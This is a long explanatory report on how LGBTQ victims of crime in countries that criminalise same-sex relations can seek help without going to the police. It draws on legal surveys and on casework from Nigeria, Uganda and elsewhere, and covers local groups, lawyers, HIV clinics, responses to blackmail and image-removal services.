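# Safer alternatives to police for LGBTQ victims of crime in countries that criminalise same-sex relations

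## The laws, the crimes and the help a victim may need

About a third of the world's countries punish consensual sex between people of the same sex. These are criminalising countries, even if their authorities have not enforced the law for decades. Lesbian, gay, bisexual, transgender and queer (LGBTQ) people who live there suffer the same crimes as their neighbours, plus some that the law makes easy to commit, and reporting these crimes to the police is often risky. For example, someone robbed on a date with a person of the same sex may have to admit to an offence to explain what happened.

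Victims can also seek help from LGBTQ organisations, lawyers, charities that help people leave, the United Nations refugee agency and embassies. Each of these is a channel, meaning any person or body a victim could turn to for help. Some victims will first ask an assistant (an AI chatbot that answers requests for advice), which may reply with a referral, meaning advice to contact a particular person, group or office. Whether the referral helps depends on facts that differ by country and sometimes change within a month, starting with the law in force.

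### How many countries criminalise

As of early December 2026, 65 countries criminalise same-sex acts, the same number as a year earlier, though the list has changed. ILGA World, a federation of more than 2,300 LGBTQ organisations, keeps a widely used database of these laws, and GCN's *Number of countries criminalising same-sex acts grew for first time* gives its total for 2025 as 65. Two countries joined the list that year. Burkina Faso criminalised same-sex acts for the first time, and an appeal court in Trinidad and Tobago largely reinstated a ban that a lower court had struck down in 2018. The total had not risen for almost a decade before that, according to ILGA World's *Pride Month*, a summary of the year's changes.

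In June 2026, Stewart (2026) added Niger to the list, bringing the total to 66, in *Homosexuality is now illegal in 66 nations*, an article for the news site Erasing 76 Crimes. Trinidad and Tobago came off the list again on 10 November, when the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, the London court that hears the country's final appeals, struck down its ban. No further appeal is possible (ETV Bharat, *Top UK Appeals Court Rules Gay Sex Not A Crime*, 2026). Including Niger and excluding Trinidad and Tobago brings both counts to 65.

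Larger differences between published totals usually come from classification. Erasing 76 Crimes (2017) listed 76 countries when ILGA listed 72, and attributed the gap to categories, since the two agreed on where the repressive laws applied. Egypt was hard to classify because its prosecutors charge men with "debauchery" under a law that does not name same-sex acts. ILGA left it off the main list but counted it in the overview. Indonesia is also hard to classify, because only some of its provinces and districts, such as Aceh, criminalise same-sex relations. An assistant should not treat a country's absence from a list as a sign that its police are safe to approach.

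The number of countries that criminalise same-sex relations has fallen over the longer term. Stewart puts it at more than 90 at the start of the 2000s and 63 at its recent low, after repeals or court rulings in Singapore, Barbados, Mauritius, Namibia, Dominica and elsewhere. The recent reversal has been mostly in West Africa. Mali criminalised in December 2024, Burkina Faso in September 2025 and Niger in 2026, while Senegal doubled its maximum sentence. El País' *Mi vida está en peligro*, written before Niger's law came to light, placed 33 of the 65 countries in Africa. Adding Niger makes 34, which is consistent with the estimate in Africanews' *New wave of anti-LGBTQ laws sweeps Africa* (2026) that only about 20 of the continent's 54 states do not criminalise.

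Reports give different dates for the start of Niger's law. Front Line Defenders' *New anti-LGBTQ+ legislation in Niger increases risks faced by Human Rights Defenders* (2026) traces the new criminal code to an ordinance of 16 February 2026 but dates its enactment to 11 June. Dalal (2026), in *Niger's New Anti-LGBTQIA+ Law Violates the Human Rights of Intersex Persons*, uses February. Human Rights Watch's *Niger 3 years of military rule deepens human rights crisis* (2026) reports that the junta adopted the code in March. For a victim, the date the law took effect matters most, and an adviser to the justice minister said this was Thursday 11 June, according to Associated Press' *Niger military junta introduces new penal code criminalizing homosexuality* (2026). Most likely, the junta signed the ordinance in February and brought it into force in June, perhaps with a step in between in March.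 The code was still not public when Human Dignity Trust published *Niger criminalises same sex intimacy for the first time in its history*, which therefore describes the offences at second hand. An assistant relying on information from 2025 would tell a user in Niamey that no such law exists.

On the latest evidence, Ghana's bill is not law, although many news reports in 2026 treated it as all but done. Parliament passed it on 29 May. Within days the Speaker told members to reconsider it because, as allAfrica's *Ghana* (2026) reported, the vote had not fully complied with the house's rules. In November the majority leader blamed the delay on drafting errors, including the way the bill calculated fines, and promised the president a corrected version before the recess. De Barros (2026), in *Ghana’s Anti-LGBTQ+ Bill*, explains that members first had to rescind the May vote and then vote again.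 According to the most recent account, Adogla-Bessa's *Sam George Rejects Minority Push for 3 to 5-Year Jail Terms* (2026), members were still arguing over sentences at the second consideration stage. Ghana is among the 65 either way, since an older criminal code already bans sex between men. The bill would also imprison people for up to three years for identifying as LGBTQ.

### What the laws punish, and how often

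Seven UN member states prescribe the death penalty for same-sex acts, by ILGA World's count, and the law is unclear in five more. Uganda's 2023 act allows life imprisonment, and death for "aggravated homosexuality". Niger's code sets a prison term of five to ten years and forbids judges to suspend the sentence or reduce it for mitigating circumstances. Senegal's prison term was one to five years until March 2026, when it rose to five to ten years, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Après le Sénégal, le Niger criminalise l'homosexualité* (2026). Burkina Faso's prison term is two to five years, and its courts can expel foreigners.

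The laws also differ in whom they cover. In Jamaica, Guyana, Grenada and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines they apply to sexual activity between men, according to the Human Dignity Trust figures that Rios, in *Gay sex ban overturned in Trinidad and Tobago*, cites. Niger's code covers women as well, and Dalal points out that the same article punishes people who "artificially change their sex at birth", which puts transgender people at risk whatever their sex lives. It also threatens those who help: anyone who finances or runs an LGBTQ organisation faces up to twenty years. (At least 61 UN member states put some legal barrier in the way of such organisations.)

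The maximum sentence is a poor guide to the risk of arrest. Trinidad and Tobago and Burkina Faso both had a maximum of five years, but the authorities in Trinidad and Tobago had not used the law in recent history. In Burkina Faso, six months after the law passed, a young man in Ouagadougou told El País that he felt he had to hide all day and that a network of LGBTQ people was sharing alerts about arrests, none of which he could confirm. Enforcement of that kind leaves few court records to count.

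Enforcement is more visible elsewhere. *The rise of anti-LGBTQ+ laws across Africa* (Marsden, 2026) reports that Senegal's authorities arrested 71 men in a single week in August 2026 on charges of "unnatural acts", and had charged more than 100 people since the new law began in March. In Niger, security forces reportedly detained at least 16 people, including senior police officers, in the month the code took effect. In the Ugandan town of Arua, neighbours photographed and informed on two women in their twenties whom they said they had seen kissing. The court refused the women bail.

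The lack of a specific offence does not protect people either. Before 2026 Niger had no law against same-sex acts between adults, yet Dalal describes police using the articles on public indecency and indecent assault to lock up LGBTQ people. Front Line Defenders record that after a judge in Niamey acquitted two young women of indecency in 2025, the government moved him to a lower administrative post.

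### Why a law that nobody enforces still gives others power

Critics of Trinidad and Tobago's unused ban said that it still sent a message. An unused ban can also help blackmailers. Suppose a man robs someone he met through a dating app and then threatens to tell the police that his victim is gay. The threat can work without a prosecution, as long as the victim thinks that going to the police is riskier than paying. An unused law is enough for this, because the victim cannot know what the officer at the desk will do, and the blackmailer loses little by bluffing.

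Arrest can do the damage on its own. An officer who holds someone overnight, reads the messages on their phone or rings their father has caused an outing, the revealing of a person's sexual orientation or gender identity without consent. If the family then throws the person out, or an employer sacks them, a later decision to drop the charge repairs none of it. The officer has the same lever as the blackmailer and can ask for money not to pull it. A victim who wants to complain about this must complain to the police. (Police in some countries have arrested people who came in to report a crime; interviews with victims show how that happens.)

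Repeal only partly protects victims of blackmail, because a blackmailer who can no longer threaten them with prison can still threaten to tell their families. Where the law remains but is rarely enforced, police may start enforcing it again, and old messages and photographs may then become evidence against people who had relied on years of police indifference.

### The crimes

Four kinds of crime recur, and they call for different help.

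Robbery and blackmail often begin on a dating app or social network. Someone uses a false profile to arrange a meeting, where one or more attackers take the victim's phone and money, sometimes film him, and afterwards demand more. This is a form of entrapment, which means luring someone into a meeting or an exchange of messages and then using it to arrest, rob or blackmail them. Police officers also do this, and victims can find it hard to tell them from criminals because robbers may claim to be police and officers may want bribes. The thief often gets the victim's contacts as well, which puts friends in danger.

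Unlike victims of the other crimes, victims of sexual assault face medical deadlines. Where the rape statute recognises only women as victims, a man who reports being raped may, legally, be describing only a prohibited sex act. Some attackers rape lesbians and transgender men with the stated aim of "correcting" them, and the attacker may be a relative or someone relatives invited.

Family violence covers beatings, confinement, forced marriage and expulsion from the home. The victim often shares a house, and sometimes a phone, with the attacker and depends on him for food, rent or school fees. Advice meant for someone attacked by a stranger, such as going home and calling a helpline, can make things worse.

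Mob attacks tend to follow outing. El País reports that a 15-year-old drummer who had been publicly named as gay was stabbed after a fight in Senegal in March 2026. In Burkina Faso, masked men broke into a party and took away a group of young men. Nobody has said who the masked men were, so a friend looking for the missing men would not know whether to try a police cell or a hospital.

### Hours, days, months

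In the first hours, a victim needs to get away from the attacker and, if hurt, see a doctor or nurse. After a rape, drugs that prevent HIV infection must be started as soon as possible and within 72 hours. Emergency contraception works for up to about five days. A clinic can give both without knowing the victim's sexual orientation, though some hospitals want a police form before they treat an assault. Outreach workers who know which clinics are discreet can help, but the new laws are pushing them to stop this work. In Niger, several community health workers told Human Rights Watch that they had suspended their work with men who have sex with men because they feared harassment or abuse.

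Over the following days, the problems become practical and legal. A blackmail victim has to save the messages, warn the people named in their phone and decide whether to pay, though payment often brings another demand. Someone in custody needs a lawyer before signing anything. Someone whose family has thrown them out needs somewhere to stay, and a shelter for women fleeing their husbands may refuse a gay man or a transgender woman.

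Moving away may mean going to another city, a neighbouring country or another continent. It takes months, sometimes far longer, and each step needs money and papers that the attacker may have taken. Many people skip the formal routes. LGBTQ associations in Senegal told El País that hundreds of activists and others had left the country or gone into hiding with relatives and friends. A trusted friend can also help, probably faster than any other source, but an assistant cannot know whom the user can trust and can only ask.

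### The channels and five questions to ask of them

The nearest organised help usually comes from a local group, meaning an LGBTQ or human-rights organisation, registered or not, that works in the victim's country. Legal aid is free or cheap help from lawyers or from paralegals, who have legal training but are not lawyers. It matters most after an arrest or a blackmail threat. Relocation groups help people at risk move to a safer place in their own country or abroad. The best known for LGBTQ people is Rainbow Railroad, a charity that began in Canada. Several emergency funds help only human rights defenders, people who work for the rights of others, so an activist may qualify when a shop assistant who has been robbed does not.

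UNHCR, the United Nations refugee agency, deals mainly with people who have already left their country. An asylum seeker is someone who has asked another state for protection, and a refugee is someone who meets the legal definition of needing it. UNHCR can propose some refugees for resettlement, which means moving them from the first country of refuge to another that has agreed to admit them. Embassies and consulates give consular assistance to their own citizens abroad. A French tourist robbed in Dakar can ask the French embassy for this assistance, but a Senegalese victim of the same robber has no claim to it.

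The same five questions apply to all of them.

1. Whom does it reach? Rules on nationality, location or activism shut some victims out, and so do distance and language when an organisation has one office in the capital.
2. How long does it take? The clock runs from the first message to actual help, and the answer only means something beside the need: three weeks is quick for a visa and useless for a rape.
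3. Does it deliver? An automatic reply or a place on a waiting list is contact, and the victim needed a bed or a lawyer. The useful figure is the share of people who asked and got what they asked for.
4. Does it still exist? Groups lose funding, close their offices under threat or go underground, and their web pages can stay up for years afterwards.
5. What exposure does it bring? Exposure is the danger that contacting the channel itself reveals the victim to police, family or criminals, for instance through a phone that relatives check or an impostor who answers in the group's name.

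Making a group easy to find can make it less safe. A frightened newcomer can easily find a group with a public address and a busy social media page, but so can the police. A group that takes clients only through people it already knows is safer for them, but it will never reach victims who know nobody, and they are the most likely to be asking a chatbot.

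## Interviews and surveys: what victims meet at the police station and whom else they tell

Police in criminalising countries have arrested people who came to report crimes against themselves, including rape. The widest evidence comes from two ILGA World studies of how states enforce their laws. *Our Identities Under Arrest* (Botha, 2021) compiled more than 900 cases, nearly all since 2000, in which authorities in 72 countries acted against people for consensual same-sex acts or for their gender expression (how they dress, speak and carry themselves). For the second edition, researchers reviewed more than a thousand cases and found that at least 32 UN member states had enforced such laws in the first half of 2023 (ILGA World, *New report highlights severe spikes in arrests and prosecutions*, 2023).

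### Victims who became suspects

For the 2021 study, Botha looked for patterns of arrest in news reports, UN documents, other organisations' research and conversations with activists. Botha identified eight common methods, including arresting crime victims, raids, street searches and tip-offs from neighbours. In many cases, something in the victim's account or manner made the officers suspicious. In 2016, Cameroon's government acknowledged to the UN Human Rights Committee that its ban might make LGBT people feel unsafe reporting crimes.

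The study helps explain how a complaint turns into an arrest. Some people tell the police freely about same-sex acts without realising that they are confessing to an offence. Botha also found that some thieves and mob members escaped justice by telling officers that the person they had robbed or beaten was LGBT.

Victims who hand police their phone to show a blackmailer's threats also risk being charged themselves, because private pictures and conversations on dating apps were a main source of evidence in many of the cases.

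Police in many of these countries force suspects to undergo anal examinations, which cannot show whether someone has had anal sex and which UN experts class as torture. Some authorities have also used them on people who reported rape. They reportedly refused to arrest the alleged rapist because they believed the victim had had anal sex before, and often charged the victim instead. Lebanon banned the examinations in 2012, though officers there kept using them on some detainees, and Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled them unlawful in 2018. Tunisia has required consent since 2017, but its police and courts have treated refusal as a sign of guilt.

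None of this gives a rate, and Botha warns against using the collection for statistics. It misses many cases that appear in official figures. Cameroon recorded 36 criminal investigations for homosexuality in 2011, of which Botha could find three. Morocco charged 170 people in 2018, and Botha found none of those cases individually. The study also leaves out harassment that seemed to come from an officer's own prejudice rather than a wider policy. It might therefore omit a policeman who took a bribe from a robbery victim and sent him home, although this could be the more likely outcome for the victim. Most of the arrests Botha found never led to a trial, and many ended when the detainee paid.

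### What followed a report in Nigeria

The Initiative for Equal Rights (TIERs), a Nigerian human-rights organisation, collects reports of abuse each year from a network of local groups. Nigerian law punishes same-sex relationships with up to 14 years in prison, and some northern states allow the death penalty. For TIERs' *2024 Human Rights Violations Report* (2025), 24 groups took reports by phone, online, and from peers and eyewitnesses, and recorded them on a standard form. They verified 556 cases with 850 victims between December 2023 and August 2024. Private individuals were the only perpetrators in 490 cases, so most were crimes that a victim might ordinarily report to the police. In 84 cases, the attackers used "kito", the Nigerian name for entrapment through a false online profile.

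Three of the accounts describe what happened after someone went to the authorities or spoke out. TIERs changed all the names. Chike, a student who also worked as a massage therapist, went to a customer's flat in Lagos in December 2023. Nine men assaulted him, took two phones and his equipment, and forced him to film himself naked. His report helped the police catch the gang three months later. The officers also questioned him about having the gay dating app Grindr on his phone and asked to search it, but he refused.

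Ade is a lawyer who went with a client to a Lagos police station in March 2024 to identify an attacker, probably from the same gang. One of the suspects said that he had slept with Ade and that Ade was gay. The police detained Ade as a gang member, insulted him, threatened to reveal his sexual orientation and refused to let him consult a lawyer of his own. He got out because a TIERs representative happened to be in the building, and a court later dropped him from the case for lack of evidence. (Legal-aid casework gives a fuller picture of what a lawyer's presence changes.)

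In the third account, Tamara's mother took him to a pastor for "healing", and the pastor repeatedly sexually abused him. The police harassed Tamara for speaking up about the abuse.

Chike's report did lead to arrests, so Nigerian police sometimes act. But they were after a gang that had robbed many people, and a victim of a lone blackmailer has less to offer them. Even in this case, the police treated one of their own witnesses as a possible offender.

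Complaining about the police themselves looks even harder. Officers stopped a man called Great on his way to work, read his messages and made him transfer 800,000 naira. They then filmed him saying he was a gay sex worker and threatened to arrest him and use the video if he told anyone about the payment. Another man, Chidi, paid 150,000 naira for his release and had to sign a statement that it was voluntary. If either man complained, the police would already have a video or signed statement that contradicts him. Most victims of police misconduct in Nigeria stay silent for fear of becoming targets again, according to Context's *LGBTQ+ Nigerians recount police abuses under 'weaponised' law*.

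TIERs recorded 89 cases of extortion and 118 of harassment in 2024, counting all perpetrators. Context attributes all of these to law enforcement, but state agents took part in only 67 of the year's cases, so the true police figures must be lower. Still, the UK Home Office's *Country policy and information note* (2025) on Nigeria, which British officials use to decide asylum claims, accepts that the police sometimes subject LGBT people to beatings, blackmail, extortion and sexual assault.

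A Nigerian who wants to complain about an officer without entering a police station could try the National Human Rights Commission, a state body. Its executive secretary told a TIERs symposium in December 2025 that its mandate obliges it to serve every Nigerian regardless of sexual identity (National Human Rights Commission, 2025). Such a public commitment is unusual for a state body in a criminalising country, but the speech doesn't show how the commission's staff treat complainants. At the same symposium, Maduagwu (2025), in *Overview of the 2025 Report on Human Rights Violations*, urged the commission to make its training on sexual orientation and gender identity permanent.

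### Women and transgender people

Only 73 of the 850 victims TIERs counted were women who are not transgender, against 649 men, but lesbian and bisexual women are not necessarily safer. *Experience of and factors associated with violence against sexual and gender minorities* (Müller, Daskilewicz and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 3,798 people, conducted between 2016 and 2019 in nine countries of eastern and southern Africa, most of which criminalised same-sex acts at the time. Of the respondents, 56% had experienced physical or sexual violence in their lives and 29% in the past year. Lifetime rates were at least as high for lesbians and bisexual women as for gay men.

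| Group | Any violence, lifetime | Any violence, past year | Sexual violence, lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender women | 73% | 45% | 54% |
| Gender non-conforming people | 70% | 37% | 56% |
| Bisexual women | 62% | 33% | 48% |
| Lesbians | 57% | 28% | 40% |
| Gay respondents | 55% | 30% | 36% |
| Transgender men | 54% | 33% | 41% |
| Bisexual men | 47% | 25% | 32% |

The groups overlap, since a transgender man may also be gay or bisexual. The data make it likely that TIERs misses women, but they cannot prove it because they are seven to ten years old and do not include Nigeria. Many of the groups that report to TIERs do health work, some of it specifically with men, and a woman whose husband or brother attacks her may never come across them.

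Family pressure also dominates the interviews with women. For Human Rights Watch's *This Is Why We Became Activists* (2023), researchers in 2022 interviewed 66 lesbian, bisexual and queer activists, lawyers and movement leaders in 26 countries, some of which do not criminalise same-sex relations. Forced marriage and pressure to marry men were the abuses they reported most often. In Malawi, the husband of a bisexual woman has twice assaulted her girlfriend, Asante. The wife wants a divorce but cannot afford one. If Asante went to the police, she would have to explain why this man keeps attacking her, which would mean disclosing a relationship that is illegal in Malawi. Distance is another obstacle for rural women. Andrea, who receives complaints from lesbian farmworkers, told the researchers that a victim of assault may have to travel 300 or 400 kilometres to report it and that people usually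 do not believe her.

Women who look masculine attract police attention before they say anything. Botha records that police in Burundi detained a woman in 2011 because of her hairstyle. Lesbians in several countries have got into trouble for refusing the advances of men, including police officers. Amani, a Tunisian writer interviewed by Human Rights Watch, has experienced violence, sexual harassment and arbitrary arrest by the police, and began avoiding their checkpoints even when she had done nothing wrong. In Nigeria, TIERs found that when women fall victim to kito, the attacker often wears a law-enforcement uniform, whether or not he is a real officer, and this gives the women even less reason to trust the police.

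Transgender people who report a crime can be arrested before anyone discusses it, because officers normally ask for identification and the sex on the card may not match the person's appearance. Botha found that police also commonly assume that transgender women are sex workers, and demand sex from those they detain. In 2021 a court in Cameroon sentenced two transgender women to five years in prison on charges that included lacking identity cards. SDDirect (2023), a British consultancy, cites research in which 59% of transgender and gender-diverse people in the Caribbean had experienced police violence, with sex workers at the highest risk. That figure covers the whole region, including countries that do not criminalise same-sex relations, so it does not show how common violence is in any one police force.

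Transgender men are the hardest group to advise. TIERs found only 12 among the victims it counted, though two in five transgender men in the nine-country survey had experienced sexual violence. Police tend to treat them as women, so a transgender man with a girlfriend may fall under the law in countries that ban sex between women.

### Friends, relatives and peers

Victims who avoid the police usually rely on people they know. Botha found that people the authorities target depend largely on their community and peers, if they get any help at all. Friends and supporters have raised money online for bail and for prisoners' food and soap.

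Many victims might have to come out to get help from their household. Only a third of the people in the nine-country survey lived with someone who knew their sexual orientation or gender identity, and fewer than a quarter had neighbours who knew. There is also reason for caution about neighbours, because respondents whose neighbours knew had about 1.9 times the odds of having experienced violence, after the researchers allowed for factors such as HIV status. Since respondents answered all the questions at one time, the survey cannot show whether the violence or the neighbours' knowledge came first. Neighbours who knew may have attacked people or told others, but an attack may also have been how the neighbours found out.

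Relatives are an especially uncertain source of help. Perpetua, a transgender Nigerian, fled to a cousin's house after their parents threw them out in February 2024. The family tracked Perpetua there and had them thrown out again.

Friends who want to help a victim may not be able to. A Nigerian called Israel shared his location with four people when he went to meet a man from a dating app. His attackers found this on his phone, which showed them whom they could extort. They rang one of the four and demanded 500,000 naira for his release. She could not raise the money and eventually blocked them. More than half of respondents to the nine-country survey did not have enough money for basic needs, so a victim's friends may well be in the same position.

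Friends can do more when they work with an organisation. After a street gang beat a Nigerian called Pelumi with planks in 2023 and a video of it spread online, friends and activists found her psychiatric care and emergency shelter. Friends can also make the first contact. A woman called Kikelomo reported to the TIERs network that a pastor had beaten her friend to "cast away the demons in her". An assistant might therefore ask whether somebody else could contact a local group for the user, which is particularly useful when the attacker checks the user's phone.

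Many of these organisations are health groups. Of the 24 that supplied TIERs' cases, 19 have "health" in their names. Their peer educators, community members trained to give advice on HIV and sexual health, can hear about an assault during an ordinary visit. Such a visit is also easier to explain to relatives than a trip to an LGBTQ office. But the groups are at risk too. TIERs reports that police have raided clinics and health talks on the pretext that a gay wedding was taking place, and in 2024 online campaigns led some northern groups to close their offices and go into hiding. Only 18 groups contributed to the 2025 report, mainly, according to Maduagwu, because of the "Stop-Work Order" that suspended US foreign aid.

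Community warnings can protect people who have not yet become victims. Meng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Deception on Gay Dating Apps*, interviewed 22 gay men in China about fraud and false identities on dating apps. The men learned to recognise common tricks from one another's stories. The researchers attribute this partly to the risk that reporting to the authorities, or even to the app, would reveal a man's sexuality. China decriminalised homosexuality in 1997, so the fear of outing can keep people away from the police even where same-sex relations are legal.

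### After a sexual assault, treatment comes before any report

A rape victim can take a few days, if necessary, to decide whether to report the crime, but treatment to prevent HIV has to start within 72 hours of exposure. The limit exists because the virus needs some time to spread from where it entered the body and establish itself in immune cells. Antiretroviral drugs can stop it from multiplying during that time, but a short course cannot clear an established infection. The patient takes the drugs for 28 days, and every hour of delay before the first dose makes them less likely to work. TIERs recorded 72 cases of sexual assault in nine months, so this situation is not rare.

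A victim who goes to the police first may lose much of the three days. Where police use anal examinations, the victim may also meet a doctor working for the investigation. It is safer to go straight to a clinic, where staff need to know what kind of contact took place and when, but not how the victim met the attacker.

HIV clinics may be the best choice where they exist, because they stock the drugs that prevent HIV infection and have experience with the people most at risk. They also see many victims of violence, whether or not their staff ask about it. About a fifth of the respondents in the nine-country survey were already receiving HIV care, and 40% of these had experienced violence in the past year, compared with 26% of the others. People who already have HIV do not need the preventive drugs, but may need other treatment after an assault.

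Going to a clinic can also be risky. openDemocracy sent reporters to health facilities in East Africa and found some that offered counselling against homosexuality, though a man at one of them said that the reporters had been misled. One person told the site that they might get very sick and still not go for a check-up. The pills can also be dangerous to carry, since police in some countries have treated HIV medicine or condoms as evidence of homosexuality. Officers would recognise a month's supply if they stopped a rape victim at a checkpoint. This risk is a poor reason to refuse the drugs, but victims can ask the clinic about packaging and storage.

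Confidentiality rules differ by country, and some states require health workers to report certain assaults to the police, most often those on children. Before giving a name, a patient can ask whether staff have to tell the police and what they will write in the file. If a hospital insists on a police form, a peer educator may know a clinic that doesn't. An assistant that is unsure of the local rule should say so and still make the deadline for treatment clear, because a victim who spends two days looking for a perfectly discreet clinic may miss it.

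### How often does reporting go well?

Nobody knows how often police mistreat LGBTQ people who report crimes. A gay man who reports a burglary, never mentions his private life and gets his laptop back has no reason to tell a human-rights group. His case is missing from ILGA World's collection and from TIERs' totals, which include only incidents that someone saw as abuse. The worst outcomes can also be missing, since a victim who paid an officer to forget the matter may keep it secret. ILGA World notes that many victims of police abuse don't complain because they fear suffering again.

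A survey could do better by asking every victim whether they reported the crime and what happened next. Müller and colleagues asked about the kind of violence, who committed it, whether it had happened in the past year and how it had affected people since. They describe no question about the police, and readers cannot calculate a reporting rate from their results.

Even with such a question, the answers would come disproportionately from people who already know an organisation or someone connected to one. Müller and Daskilewicz (2019), in *Are we doing alright?*, the original report on the survey, list the local organisations that helped to find participants, including two in Ethiopia whose names they withheld for safety. Recruiting through trusted groups and meeting places was probably the only responsible method, and for security the teams kept no count of how many people they approached.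 The activists and lawyers in the Human Rights Watch interviews are even better connected. An isolated victim in a small town, who can look for help only on a phone, is the least likely to appear in any of these studies. Such a person may be in more danger at the police station because they have nobody to call, or in less danger if the officers have never heard rumours about them.

An assistant therefore cannot honestly give a percentage to a user who asks how risky it is to report a crime, but it can ask what the user would have to tell the police. Someone whose car was stolen from the street can report the theft without mentioning a partner, but a man robbed on a date with another man probably cannot explain what happened without revealing the date.

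## Casework records: what lawyers and legal-aid groups can do

A lawyer or paralegal can work out what a victim would have to tell the police, and what might follow, before the victim speaks to an officer. The longest public record of this work comes from Uganda. The Human Rights Awareness and Promotion Forum (HRAPF), which gives free legal aid from Kampala and three regional desks, has reported every month on its LGBTQ cases since the Anti-Homosexuality Act came into force on 30 May 2023, and published its fortieth monthly report in October 2026.

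### What the Ugandan case files contain

By the end of January 2026, HRAPF's network had handled 2,178 cases involving LGBTQ people, according to 76 Crimes' *Violence against Uganda's LGBTQI+ community surges in new year* (2026). In 969 of them, someone had targeted the client because of their sexuality or gender. In the rest, the client needed legal help for some other reason. Collins and Caffery break down the targeted cases up to December 2025 in *Continued assaults on LGBTQI people in Uganda*.

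| What happened | Cases | People affected |
|---|---|---|
| Eviction | 395 | 479 |
| Violence or threats | 388 | 474 |
| Arrest | 151 | 299 |
| Other | 22 | 24 |

The arrest cases involved about two people each, which suggests that police often detain friends, partners or whole gatherings together. In October 2025, HRAPF recorded three arrest cases involving 11 people in total.

HRAPF's figures have no separate row for blackmail, so they don't give a total for it, although the files contain plenty of cases. In January 2026, a man's date threatened to have him beaten unless he paid, and HRAPF counted this as a threat of violence. A month earlier, a man arranged a date on a gay app, and two policemen turned up to meet him. They took him to the station, demanded money for his release and held him for four days. HRAPF presumably counted that case as an arrest.

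Evictions made up much of the early caseload. HRAPF counted 19 among the 46 targeted cases of the law's first month (HRAPF 2023) and 30 among 59 in January 2024. Two years later there were two among 13. Fading public excitement about the law may explain part of the fall, but HRAPF also thinks that many cases go unreported and that local communities settle others themselves.

Figures from other countries measure different things. A coalition of Kenyan rights groups recorded at least 2,100 cases of violence and harassment in the year to September 2024, according to The Standard's *Over 2,100 attacks on sexual and gender minorities reported in Kenya* (2025). That is nearly six times HRAPF's yearly average of targeted cases, but it does not show that Kenya is six times as dangerous, because HRAPF counts only cases that it or its partner groups have verified and handled. The TIERs totals for Nigeria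 give little indication of how many victims had a lawyer.

HRAPF's totals do not show how the cases ended. The best evidence on this is the Danish Immigration Service's *Uganda* (2025), which draws on 14 interviews in Kampala in April 2025. No court had convicted anyone under the Anti-Homosexuality Act by then. The Director of Public Prosecutions insisted on reviewing every charge, which delayed most of them, and courts usually dismissed the others for lack of evidence. Police used the older penal code instead, but HRAPF reported no convictions under that code's ban on same-sex acts either.

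Most of the harm therefore happens before any trial, sometimes when police out the suspect at a press conference, so a lawyer has to get involved early to prevent it.

### From the first conversation to the police station

The first conversation should take place where nobody can overhear it, and on a different phone if the attacker can access the victim's. The lawyer will ask what happened, who else knows, what the attacker has in his possession and whether any police officer is already involved. The victim should be frank about the same-sex part of the story, because the lawyer cannot prepare for it if they first hear about it from the police.

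In Uganda, a paralegal is often the first person to hear a client's account. According to AJWS's *Against All Odds*, HRAPF has trained LGBTQ people and sex workers as paralegals since 2012, partly because it struggled at first to find lawyers willing to do the work. Many clients will find it easier to talk to someone from their own community. In a small town, though, the paralegal may also know the client's former partner, so the client can reasonably ask for someone else.

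Next, the lawyer judges the risk of prosecution by asking what evidence the police would have against the victim. A Danish NGO's representative in Uganda told the Danish Immigration Service that proof of homosexuality in practice requires catching two people in the act, so the victim's own statement may be the best evidence the police can get. The lawyer may advise the victim to report a theft without saying how they met the thief, but should not let them invent a different story. A false statement can itself be an offence, and the thief may have messages that disprove it.

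The lawyer can also help preserve evidence without giving the police access to the private messages on the victim's phone. The victim can send the lawyer copies of the threats, with the sender's number or profile, the dates and any payment receipts, and then leave the phone somewhere safe when going to the police. Deleting everything destroys the proof of the crime and may be illegal once an investigation has begun, so the victim should ask the lawyer first. After an assault, the victim can collect dated photographs and a clinic's note of the injuries before deciding whether to report it.

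If the police arrest the victim, the lawyer goes to the station, asks for the legal grounds, sits in on the questioning and stops the client from signing a statement they have not read. The lawyer can also object to a phone search or an anal examination. Officers do not always allow this. HRAPF has documented cases in which they refused detainees access to lawyers and family, so relatives did not know where the detainees were. A friend who knows which station to ring can save the lawyer many hours.

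Police can release a detainee on bond, which is a promise to come back, or a court can grant bail. In January 2026 police arrested a Ugandan after someone he had met through TikTok reported him, and released him on bond two days later. Others have waited weeks, although the law limits police custody to 48 hours. HRAPF has often applied for habeas corpus, a court order to bring a detainee before a judge. Courts usually grant it, but the police then wait for the Attorney General's advice on the order, and the client spends several more days in custody.

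Bail costs money and often requires people willing to vouch for the defendant. Both are hard to find for someone whose family has just disowned them. A Ugandan civil liberties organisation told the Danish Immigration Service that bail in LGBTQ cases can be very high because the people who set it are morally outraged. The organisation had raised the money for some defendants.

### Answering a blackmailer

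A blackmailer who threatens to report a former partner for having sex with him would also incriminate himself. In one of HRAPF's cases from December 2025, a man got around this by threatening to say that the client had lured him home and "recruited" him. The client paid, but the man kept asking for more money.

This is the usual argument against paying, and it is a good one, but some blackmailers do carry out their threats. Someone who would lose their home that night if exposed may reasonably stall, or even pay once, to gain a few days to move. A lawyer or paralegal can help them decide whether and how to reply by asking who the blackmailer is, what he can prove and whom he could tell. If he is a former partner with a known address and something to lose, a lawyer's letter pointing out that extortion is a crime may stop him, and HRAPF also offers mediation. If he is a stranger using a false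 profile, there is no address to send a letter to, and receiving one would show him that his victim can afford a lawyer.

Meanwhile the victim can change passwords, hide their list of friends and warn the people the blackmailer is most likely to contact. The victim should save the blackmailer's profile and messages before blocking him or reporting the account, because the platform may remove both.

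StopNCII, a free service from the British charity SWGfL, can help if the threat involves intimate pictures. The victim selects the picture on their own device, which calculates a hash, a string of characters that identifies the image. The device sends StopNCII the hash but not the picture. StopNCII then shares the hash with participating platforms, including Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which can detect and remove matching uploads.

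Hash-matching does not stop the blackmailer from sending the picture to the victim's father in a private message, which may be the main threat. Companies that have not joined can ignore the hash, and a cropped or edited copy may not match. The victim also needs a copy of the picture, and may not have one if the blackmailer filmed it secretly or stole the phone. StopNCII covers only nude and sexual images, so a photograph of two clothed men kissing does not qualify, though either man could lose his home in Kampala because of it. The service is for adults. Someone who was under 18 in the picture can use Take It Down, a similar service from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States.

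Digital helplines can recover a hijacked account or log a stolen phone out of its owner's email, which image removal cannot do. Access Now, an international digital-rights organisation, runs one for activists, journalists and civil-society groups, so an ordinary victim would probably need a local group to make the request.

If the blackmailer publishes, HRAPF advises the victim to ignore it and wait for attention to pass. Some Ugandans take a loud denial as proof that the accusation is true.

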